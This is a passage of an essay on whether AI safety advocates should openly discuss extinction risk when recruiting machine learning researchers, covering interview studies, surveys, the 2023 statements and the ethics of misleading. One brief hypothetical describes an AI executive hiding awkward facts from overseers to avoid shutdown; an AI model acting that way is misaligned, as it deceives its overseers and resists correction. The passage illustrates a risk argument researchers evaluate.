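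In their written comments, the researchers repeatedly asked for empirical evidence and said they wanted to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and a focus on existential risk or fears. Gates and Burns noted that effective altruists tend to like the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, which ranked in the bottom three. They also wanted more short technical primers and more lists of problems that a machine learning researcher could start on immediately, much as Hendrycks had recommended.

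The ranking doesn't clearly support strategic reticence. Steinhardt's posts, which barely mention alignment, did rank above the work of Cotra and Carlsmith, who are very direct about existential risk. But Gates, whose talk is about alignment and existential risk throughout, came joint second with Bowman, who told his readers that the danger was potentially catastrophic. Participants could also see who had written what, which gave Bowman and Gates an advantage over Carlsmith, a philosopher, and Cotra, an employee of a grant-maker. Bowman belongs to the field he was addressing, and Gates was reporting what similar researchers had said. One commenter suggested repeating the study with eminent machine learning researchers' names on Cotra's essay, but Gates doubted that they would have the money or the access to enough researchers.

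The fixed order may also have affected the ratings. Carlsmith's piece came straight after the favourite, and Gates's talk came after the three least popular pieces, so it may have been a relief. Participants had also been corresponding with Gates, who had not yet paid them. Gates thought this made little difference, because they criticised the material freely.

Nobody asked the participants whether a piece had changed their minds. One commenter pointed out that an article that didn't discuss AI risk could have won. Another guessed that the typical researcher would read Steinhardt and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment was a field of research and why people feared catastrophe. A third objected to the exercise's assumption that the arguments were right and needed only better presentation. After skimming the comments, this commenter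 thought many participants already knew the basic ideas and did not accept them.

### What 97 researchers objected to

Gates's interviews give a better idea of what researchers did not accept. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. About two-thirds worked in universities. Thirty-eight were doctoral students, and only three were full professors.

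Gates invited researchers to a paid video conversation of 40 to 60 minutes about what they saw as the largest benefits and risks of AI. The invitation, Gates later remarked, "notably didn't mention AI safety", so Gates was reticent at first and became candid during the conversation. Very few people replied even to this mild invitation, and Gates thought those who did were friendlier than most.

Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates's example was an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 called this argument valid and 58 called it invalid, so some did both. Objectors said that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, that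 they would test systems before release, or that alignment did not need to be perfect. Some said that humans are badly aligned with one another too.

The second argument was instrumental convergence. In this scenario, the AI chief executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, so it starts leaving awkward facts out of the memos it sends them for approval. Again, 55 people accepted the argument at some point. The most common objections were that nobody would give a system an objective that led to this, and that people or other AI systems would be watching.

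These objections are to the argument itself, so softer wording would not answer them. A recruiter who presented only an engineering problem would avoid them, but would never find out that the researcher expected ordinary testing to be enough.

About three-quarters of the researchers expected AI of roughly human breadth to arrive eventually, but only a third of those thought it might come within 50 years. Gates concluded in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (2022) that people had to expect such AI before they would worry about it. Sympathy for both arguments was somewhat more common among researchers at higher-ranked universities and those with stronger citation records. This is evidence against the idea that only people on the fringes of the field take the danger seriously, though Gates looked at many correlations and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

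Gates asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested and three already did such work. Those who were interested wanted a specific question close to their existing research. Gates therefore advises recruiters to offer researchers concrete projects they can add to their current work, rather than general philosophical ideas.

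### What they did afterwards

Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Forty-two said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said they had done something new at work because of it. That is a lot for a single conversation with a stranger, but Gates had no comparison group and did not ask which way their beliefs had changed. Interviewees who had called the first argument valid were less likely than the rest to report a lasting effect (45% did).

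The 12 who acted had all either told Gates they were not interested in alignment research or not answered the question. The 13 who had expressed interest reported no new actions. These numbers are small, but they are reason to distrust ratings and polite enthusiasm as measures of recruitment. Sympathy for the arguments did not predict a lasting effect either. The best sign of one was whether people said, at the end of the interview, that they had changed their minds about something.

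Gates went on to found Arkose, an organisation that phoned machine learning professionals about AI safety. Its callers openly raised existential and catastrophic risks, then discussed research directions that suited the listener's expertise. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose spoke to 311 people for an average of 37 minutes. About half gave feedback straight afterwards, and 78% of those said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. That is about two in five of all 311 people, assuming the call helped nobody else.

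Most of these effects were modest. Arkose found that, of 86 people who answered an earlier version of the question, 62% expected to move faster by up to three months and 14% by three months to a year. Only three people reported a significant change of direction. Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of funding.

Arkose's results show that a recruiter can mention extinction and still have a useful conversation with a machine learning professional. But only 2.3% of the people it emailed responded, and those who book a call about AI safety are unlikely to be hostile to the subject. Arkose also combined candour with the engineering approach, so it is unclear which of the two made the conversations useful.

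### Does knowledge cause concern?

If researchers dismiss the danger because they have never heard the arguments for it, a recruiter should explain those arguments. Severin Field took this view after surveying 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field had emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors from the NeurIPS conference.

Field asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. Although the survey's abstract describes 21% as having heard of instrumental convergence, these were the people who said they knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and the rest knew a little. A third knew no more than the name of the alignment problem. (At NeurIPS in 2024, someone stopped 38 people in the conference hall and found that only 24 could say what the letters AGI stand for.)

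Respondents who knew more about AI safety tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Respondents who knew instrumental convergence better were also less likely to think that others overstated catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

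Field suggested that scepticism may come more from ignorance of the research than from disagreement with it. But people who are already afraid have a reason to read about AI safety, which would produce the same correlation between familiarity and worry. About ten of Field's 111 respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. They knew the vocabulary far better than the others and were far more worried, so they may account for much of the correlation. They can't fully explain it, because Gates also found that researchers who had heard of AI safety were slightly more sympathetic, in a sample that included only three people working on alignment. Even in that sample, sympathetic researchers may have paid more attention when the subject came up.

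Field's survey also included an experiment that could test whether reading a text changes participants' views. The survey software randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts. Three were Russell's account of why experts fear misaligned AI, an older warning by Bill Joy about several technologies, and a vivid forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner of very powerful AI in the near future. The fourth was a Wired article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading.

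Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the alarming texts did not clearly raise it more than the Wired article did. Participants found Russell the most convincing. One complained that a text offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to forecasts made by extending a line on a graph.

This is the closest there is to a direct test of candour on AI experts, but it was too small to settle much. Only 87 people reached the final part, about 22 for each text. Comparing only the groups' final answers would probably have detected a difference only if it was about one point or more on the five-point scale, which is a lot to expect from five minutes' reading. Field asked the same people twice, which makes smaller differences somewhat easier to detect. The result makes it unlikely that a short text converts or repels experts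 in large numbers, but it leaves open what a long conversation or a year of reading might do.

A more recent study, at Harvard in March 2026, compared newcomers with people who knew the subject. Soares gave a 13-minute talk on why superintelligence would cause extinction, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, they report survey answers from 89 people who responded before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%.

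Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The experts had not started out more worried than the others, so their estimates could still have risen. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to weigh the counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing.

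The audience had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, there was no control group, and Soares was studying the effect of his own speech. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, in any subject. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that a plain statement that works on the public will also work on machine learning researchers, since people who already know the arguments have less to learn from hearing them again.

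Researchers may need little persuasion that safety matters in general. A strong majority of the 524 researchers surveyed for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) wanted the field to prioritise safety research, and only 17% of Field's experts thought that safety work often wastes time. By 2025 many leading researchers were also worried about something close to the old idea of an intelligence explosion. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies, so a recruiter might reasonably start with different points for each group.

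### Experiments on the public

Much larger experiments exist, but they tested members of the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) examined the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential threats, some about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and some about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ in content but not in style.

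The items about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people rated the impact of present harms somewhat lower after reading about extinction, but the next, larger experiment found no such drop. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

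This removes one objection to candour, at least for the public, but extinction may not be the best subject for rousing people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Neither team measured whether anybody took up research, and a scientist may react to the quality of an argument about extinction in a way that a newspaper reader would not.

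### An experiment that could decide the matter

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigned machine learning researchers to a candid or a reticent introduction and then tracked what they worked on. Calls like Arkose's would be a good place to run one. The experimenters would send every researcher the same neutral invitation, then randomly assign those who accepted to one of two groups. Both groups would hear about the same research problems for the same length of time. In one group, the caller would begin by saying how likely they think extinction is, and why. In the other, the caller would give only the engineering reasons for working on these problems, all of them true. The experimenters could also randomize whether the caller was an established machine learning researcher, to separate the effect of the message from that of the messenger.

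After a year, the experimenters would tell participants what the callers believed and which version each participant had heard. They would then ask participants whether they felt misled, would take another call, and would recommend one to a student. After two years, reviewers who did not know who had heard which version would read the participants' papers and count work on loss of control separately from other safety work.

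The rival views predict different results. If Hendrycks was right in 2021, more people in the reticent group should start safety work of some kind. If a plain statement is a useful filter, the candid group should produce fewer recruits but more work on loss of control. And if listeners notice evasion, as Soares believes, the candid group should trust the callers more.

The main difficulty is recruiting enough participants. If 10% of one group and 15% of the other took up safety work, the experimenters would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At Arkose's response rate, they would have to email about 59,000 researchers, which would have taken Arkose more than two years at its fastest pace.

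An experiment that used a neutral invitation would also fail to measure how many people a candid one would have put off before the call. That is easier to test, by varying the email and counting the replies. If mentioning extinction cut the response rate from 2.3% to 1.5%, about 4,600 emails of each kind would probably be enough to detect the drop, and Arkose could have sent that many in under five months.

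## Did the events of 2023 show that reticence had been unnecessary?

The nearest thing to a test of candour came in the spring of 2023, when several of the most respected scientists in AI said publicly, within ten weeks, that AI might end humanity. They kept their standing. If they could accept the idea so quickly, advocates may have wasted more than a decade softening it.

### Three events in ten weeks

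On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They questioned whether people should let machines spread propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs, and whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter does not use the word "extinction", but its notes cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper on existential risk, alongside research on the present harms of language models. The institute's page now lists 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning.

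Geoffrey Hinton, another founder, left Google soon afterwards. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reported his departure on 1 May. According to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton cited his age, 75, and a change of mind about machine intelligence as reasons. The same week, he told a conference that humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence".

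On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Norvig, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. Hendrycks, who had kept existential risks implicit in a paper for researchers two years earlier, was now asking researchers to sign a statement that explicitly mentioned extinction.

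The May statement is much better evidence of what scientists believed than the March letter. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories of the letter and heard from 37, almost none of whom had signed with much hope of a pause. A large majority did not, in the words of one, "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about". The computer scientist Moshe Vardi said he disagreed with almost every line. People signed because they wanted developers to slow down, regulators to act, or the public to pay attention.

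The study was a course project with a small sample, and people who answer such emails may differ from those who don't. Still, a letter that listed many harms evidently attracted people who did not share the fear of extinction, and its passage about nonhuman minds did not deter them.

### Three explanations

Defenders of candour can say that scientists would have listened all along if someone had told them plainly. If so, those who changed their minds in 2023 should mostly be people who had never heard the argument, or had heard only a mild version, and who raised their estimates of the danger when they heard it in full.

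New AI systems may have changed the scientists' minds instead. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. If these systems were the reason, the scientists could have known the argument for years and set it aside because human-level AI seemed remote. In that case, their forecasts of when such AI would arrive should have changed more than their views on how dangerous it would be.

People who recruit through engineering problems can also claim some credit, arguing that years of quiet technical work made AI safety respectable and produced researchers with enough standing to sign. If they are right, many of the signatories should have come from technical safety research.

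### How Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton had encountered the argument at least eight years earlier. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a meeting at the Royal Society in London where he talked with Bostrom. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070". He thought that political systems would use it to terrorise people, and he said he carried on with his research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When the reporter asked whether people could control an AI, he answered that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Bostrom had avoided existential risk in his speech that day, so Hinton had seen the problem without needing a blunt lecture on it.

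Hinton made the same point about control in 2023, but by then he thought AI was more likely to overtake people in 5 to 20 years than in the 30 to 50 he had once expected. Fortune (2023) quoted an interview in which he said "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He gave another interviewer two reasons. Google's language model PaLM had explained a joke he had just made up, and he had been telling people it would be a long time before AI could do that. He had also stopped believing that software had to become nearly as complex as the brain to be much more capable.

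Hinton also said that he had expected Yudkowsky to be crazy but decided after listening to him that he wasn't, although he found talk of bombing data centres unhelpful. This gives defenders of candour some support, since the bluntest advocate got a fair hearing from an eminent scientist. But PaLM had probably alarmed Hinton before he listened to Yudkowsky.

Bengio is an even clearer case, because he read a candid book on the subject and did not change his research. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reviewing a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). He intellectually understood Russell's argument about misaligned AI but still thought AI research was on a good path. Human-level AI seemed to him decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened.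 He was glad that some people studied AI safety.

When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio looked for failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by what it could do, and GPT-4 reasoned even better, apparently without using any new principle. He cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he again named ChatGPT as the turning point.

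Bengio read more about AI safety only after that, and he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. The earlier writers still mattered to him, though not in the way they had hoped, because they had written down an argument he could return to once he had a reason to. If everyone had kept quiet about superintelligence before 2022, he might have seen ChatGPT only as an impressive product.

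He also described a motive for ignoring the dangers that neither candour nor tact would easily remove. Researchers want to think of their work as good, he wrote, and it is painful to suspect that it could be greatly destructive. He thought people naturally dismiss such thoughts or take comfort in reassuring arguments.

Both men were explaining themselves after the fact, and they are only two people. Other experts saw the same systems and were not persuaded. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes him as putting the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at effectively zero.

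Something similar had happened on a smaller scale in 2014. According to The New Yorker, in October of that year the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that computers would need at least twenty more years to describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for images. Poggio dismissed it as making automatic associations without understanding the images, though he conceded that human intelligence might be the same thing.

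### What researchers already believed

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led a series of surveys of machine learning researchers, which show what less famous scientists thought before and after ChatGPT. Critch and Krueger cite the 2016 results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the later ones. Human-level AI here means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

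| Survey | Median chance of an outcome as bad as extinction | Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 5% | 2047 |

The forecast date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022 and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, but the median estimate of the danger did not change. In 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked directly about human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the median answer in both years was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

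This is what one would expect if new systems had changed researchers' minds about timing. It fits less well with the idea that they only needed to be told plainly. Grace and colleagues ran the 2023 survey in the autumn, after Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others had given a plain warning in major newspapers. If a warning from respected colleagues could raise researchers' estimates of the danger, the median should have risen.

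The figures are rough, however. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% while many individuals change their answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues got a forecast of 2047 when they asked about machines doing every task and 2116 when they asked about every occupation, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. They also surveyed 2,778 people that year, about four times as many as in 2022, and drew them from six publication venues instead of two, but found no sign that this had much effect on the answers.

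AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but Grace still described the results as "coming soon" in its October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods.

The same surveys also provide the best argument for candour. The median of 5% in 2016 means that at least half of the researchers who answered already put the chance of extinction, or something as bad, at 5% or more. That year, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12% wanted it to give less. These researchers did not need convincing that the danger was possible, and they may have kept quiet because they thought their colleagues would find the subject ridiculous.

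The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, said that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It aimed to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried, meaning that each expert would know about the others and know that the others knew. On this account, a well-placed public statement could have worked as early as 2016 without changing anyone's estimate of the risk.

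Bengio suggested that researchers might also have stayed silent out of ordinary scientific caution, and gave the example of the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. In 1939 Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. A researcher who gave extinction a 5% chance could have played down the risk for the same reason Fermi did.

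### How many signatories came from safety research

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many people who signed the May statement had worked on technical safety. The Center for AI Safety lists 50 prominent names first on its page and classes 30 of them as AI scientists. Six of the 30 had clearly done technical safety research before 2023: Amodei, Hendrycks, Russell, Anca Dragan, Shane Legg and John Schulman. Counting work on adversarial examples and safe robotics adds at least three more: Dawn Song, Ian Goodfellow and Jaime Fernández Fisac. That makes between a fifth and a third of the 30 scientists.

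Most of the rest, including the two most famous, had become known for making AI more capable. The organisers also chose these names for their prominence, and the other 300 or so may include many more safety researchers. The sample therefore shows who made the statement newsworthy, and a minority of those people came from technical safety work.

Even that minority is weak evidence for reticence. Legg was worried about AI before he co-founded DeepMind, and Russell had argued openly for years that the danger was real. Neither joined AI safety to work on an engineering problem and came to fear extinction only later. The students Hendrycks hoped to attract in 2021 were unlikely to be famous by 2023.

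Quiet technical work may have helped in a way that signature counts don't show. Hendrycks had published well-known benchmarks before he organised the statement, which fits his advice to contribute more than one complains. Researchers may see a request to sign differently when it comes from a colleague whose papers they have used. Hinton had far more standing of this kind. According to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, the man who had long handled his media relations at Google warned him that he might overshadow all his other achievements. Hinton was unmoved. "The best thing you can do with a good reputation is squander it", he said, because you can't take it with you when you're dead.

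### Did the alarm of 2023 cause a backlash?

Critics of candour can accept that scientists spoke openly in 2023 and still say it turned out badly. Amodei, who signed the May statement, argued along these lines in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. His impression was that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensational social media accounts. He wrote that they used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thought this made a backlash inevitable and left the subject politically polarised and gridlocked. By 2025 and 2026, he wrote, politicians were thinking mainly about AI's opportunities, although the danger was considerably closer than in 2023.

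Amodei described frightening possibilities himself. He imagined an AI that concludes it is playing a video game that it wins by exterminating humanity, and another that decides people deserve to die for eating animals. He objected to treating doom as certain, to the style of the warnings, and to drastic proposals. A scientist could follow all his advice and still say from the start that AI might kill everyone.

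The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this account of the backlash false in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He mainly blamed a coordinated effort by people with political and economic interests in AI, who he said used far more sensational and religious language than the people worried about AI did. He also blamed the passage of time, because people took the lack of deaths so far as proof that the warnings were overblown. He conceded that advocates had made mistakes. He had thought at the time that the pause letter was a mistake, and that some proposed laws would have covered AI systems that were too small. But he considered most advocates extraordinarily restrained, and warned that "At some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying." His example was Amodei's use of "autonomy risks" for what Mowshowitz would call AI takeover or everyone dying.

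It is hard to tell who is right, because the loud warnings, the lobbying and the uneventful months all came at once. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a network of political funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives had raised more than $75 million by 2026, but that can't show why politicians lost interest earlier. The article also faults safety advocates for preferring, for years, to meet privately with researchers, executives and policymakers, partly for fear that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. It says industry lobbyists and populist politicians then filled the silence.

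Amodei and Mowshowitz both wrote mostly about politics. Researchers showed little sign of a backlash by the autumn of 2023. Grace and colleagues found broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

### How openly people discuss extinction in 2026

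In early 2026, discussion of an AI apocalypse seemed to have faded. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wrote in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), its March introduction to an interview with Soares, that people had "just stopped talking about the end of the world". The same week, Fortune (2026) reported Hinton's view that researchers and technology companies were not giving much thought to where AI would eventually lead.

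People who wanted to talk about superintelligence were doing so less cautiously than before. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. The call has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter, which asked only for a pause. Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026. In March, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco.

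In April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who, according to Transformer, had written about existential risk from AI and posted in an online group run by PauseAI, which condemned the attack. People who fear the effects of alarming language will see this as a warning. Transformer's writer argued that climate activists have described their cause in existential terms for decades without provoking the violence one might expect if such language reliably radicalised people. One arrest and one comparison are not enough to settle whether alarming language leads to violence.

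Transformer also cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. That poll predates the American poll of September 2026, in which respondents were more alarmed.

By the autumn, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, staff at leading companies were openly discussing extinction. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The backlash that Amodei described, whatever its cause, did not keep the subject out of public discussion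 for long.

### Why 2023 cannot settle what would have worked in 2012

Suppose a researcher judges how urgent the danger is by multiplying the chance that human-level AI arrives during their career by the chance that it ends in catastrophe if it does. In 2012 they put the first at 10% and the second at 5%, which gives 0.5%. In 2023, after using GPT-4, they raise the first to 60% and leave the second at 5%, which gives 3%. The danger now seems six times as urgent, although no advocate has said anything new. To produce the same effect in 2012 by argument alone, an advocate would have had to raise the second number from 5% to 30%. These numbers are invented, but Hinton and Bengio both described a change of this kind, and the AI Impacts surveys show the same pattern.

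An advocate in 2012 could instead have argued that AI would arrive sooner than researchers expected. Some experts were already open to this. Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. According to The New Yorker, the median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050. Respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that. But an advocate could not yet show ChatGPT to anyone who disagreed, and the field's earlier failed forecasts made such predictions easy to dismiss.

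The New Yorker describes an earlier shift in opinion that also followed a technical advance. A meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California, about seven years before the article, ended in scepticism about whether worries about AI were worth discussing. In January 2015, a similar meeting in Puerto Rico produced an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which many prominent researchers signed. Deep learning had transformed the field between the two meetings, but Bostrom's book had also come out and the organisers had invited a different mix of people, so even here the effect of the technology is hard to isolate.

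The same difficulty applies to Soares's good results with officials and public figures in 2025, because his listeners had used chatbots. Wildeford had already decided in 2022 that the movement had more room to be weird than in 2014, and he may have been right both times.

But none of this shows that reticence was necessary in 2012. If researchers were going to wait for a convincing machine whatever anyone said, advocates gained little by softening their message and could have been honest without losing much. Russell's experience fits this reading. By 2015 he was warning AI researchers that breakthroughs can come overnight, citing Szilard's idea for a nuclear chain reaction, which Ernest Rutherford had dismissed. He went on to write a book about losing control of AI. His candour did not persuade Bengio, but he was still one of the field's most respected figures when he signed the statement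 in 2023. However, Russell was protected by having already co-written the field's standard textbook, and the staff of the Singularity Institute had no comparable standing.

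## When does adapting a message become deception?

Even if advocates gained little by softening what they said, the softening was not necessarily dishonest. A physics teacher who starts with falling apples instead of curved spacetime deceives nobody. Anyone who objects to strategic reticence on moral grounds has to say when adapting a message to its audience becomes deception. Philosophers have argued about this for centuries, mostly using examples about lovers, doctors and murderers at the door, and their distinctions apply fairly well to recruiters.

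### Lying, misleading, withholding and emphasis

Philosophers define lying in different ways, as James Edwin Mahon explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). On the traditional definition, a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends the other person to believe it. The statement can be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner who believes his comrade is hiding elsewhere tells his interrogators that the comrade is in the cemetery. The comrade turns out to be there, but the prisoner still lied. Likewise, a recruiter who fears extinction but tells a student that AI could never threaten humanity has lied, even if AI turns out to be harmless.

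People can also mislead by saying true things, which philosophers call paltering. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She answers, truthfully, that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but she went on a date with him last night. A recruiter also palters if a student asks why the laboratory studies robustness and the recruiter says only that companies need better content filters, hoping the student will conclude that nobody there worries about extinction.

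Someone who withholds information makes no statement about it, so a "lie of omission" is not a lie on the traditional definition. Silence can count as a statement if everyone has agreed on its meaning. A Californian court found a prospective juror guilty of perjury for failing to raise his hand in answer to questions. Even when silence is not a statement, it can deceive, since deceiving someone means intentionally causing a false belief by any means. Mahon doubts that merely leaving a person ignorant is deception. Someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is does not have a false belief, unlike someone who thinks it is Riga. By this standard, a student who has never wondered about the recruiter's motives is merely ignorant of them. But a student who assumes that the recruiter is as relaxed about AI as the rest of the department has a false belief, and the recruiter may be relying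 on it.

Adapting a message to an audience means mentioning some true things earlier or at greater length than others, which is usually harmless. But in *Secrets vs. Lies*, Mahon notes that people can deceive by disclosing information without highlighting which parts are important. He cites Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The reporter who first scrutinised its accounting used documents that Enron itself had published.

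The policy writer Dean Ball gave a milder example on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He had entered the field to defend open-source AI because he feared that a few companies would become too powerful. In public he talked more about innovation and the spread of the technology, because those arguments made sense to people at the time. He believed those arguments too, but a reader would have come away with the wrong idea of what worried him.

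The tone of a message can also mislead. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), a discussion with Habryka, OliviaJ described a typical policy pitch, in which AI has immense potential and immense risks and government should balance innovation with safety. OliviaJ, who had moved to Washington and become more sympathetic to people working with government, would not call this lying, but thought it did not sound like it came from someone who believes everyone might die.

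### Is it better to mislead than to lie?

In *Just go ahead and lie*, Saul (2012) argues that, except in a few special contexts, people who feel they need to deceive someone gain nothing morally by avoiding a false statement. Many people feel instead that misleading someone is less bad than lying. Immanuel Kant, for example, thought he could put packed luggage outside his door so that his neighbours would think he was leaving town, but that falsely telling them so would be wrong.

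According to Barber (2019) in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, she argues that any moral difference between lying and misleading would have to come from the outcome, the motive or the method. A liar and a skilled misleader can have the same motive and produce the same false belief. They then differ only in method, which she thinks matters no more than whether an attacker uses a knife or a gun. Seana Shiffrin, by contrast, argues that lying is a distinctive wrong. She belongs to a tradition that condemns lies because they abuse the practice of telling one another things, which everyone depends on.

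Barber thinks both are partly right. He agrees with Saul that lies are not a special category, but he thinks what a speaker expresses matters, whether by stating or insinuating it. In his version of a well-known example, a professor who wants to push a brilliant student out of academia writes a reference letter saying only that her English is excellent and that she attended tutorials regularly. Both statements are true, but any appointment committee will conclude that she is no good. The professor could hardly defend himself by pointing out that he never said she was.

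If Saul or Barber is right, a recruiter cannot settle the matter by saying "I never told a lie". But neither argument implies that every silence is wrong. The philosopher Sissela Bok held that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does. Mahon thinks she was too lenient, and proposes a distinction that fits recruiters well. He calls people reticent if they withhold something they do not consider relevant to the conversation, and secretive if they withhold something they do. A passenger with an inoperable tumour need not mention it to the stranger in the next seat, but he is being secretive if he does not tell his children.

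Mahon thinks that keeping a secret needs an excuse, while reticence does not. The excuse is often easy to find, as with a surprise party or the names of a journal's reviewers. He argues that someone keeping a secret would want to be told it if the positions were reversed, and so treats the listener as less deserving of the information. Much of what this debate calls strategic reticence would be secrecy in Mahon's terms, because people seldom withhold facts strategically when they consider them irrelevant.

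### The strict view

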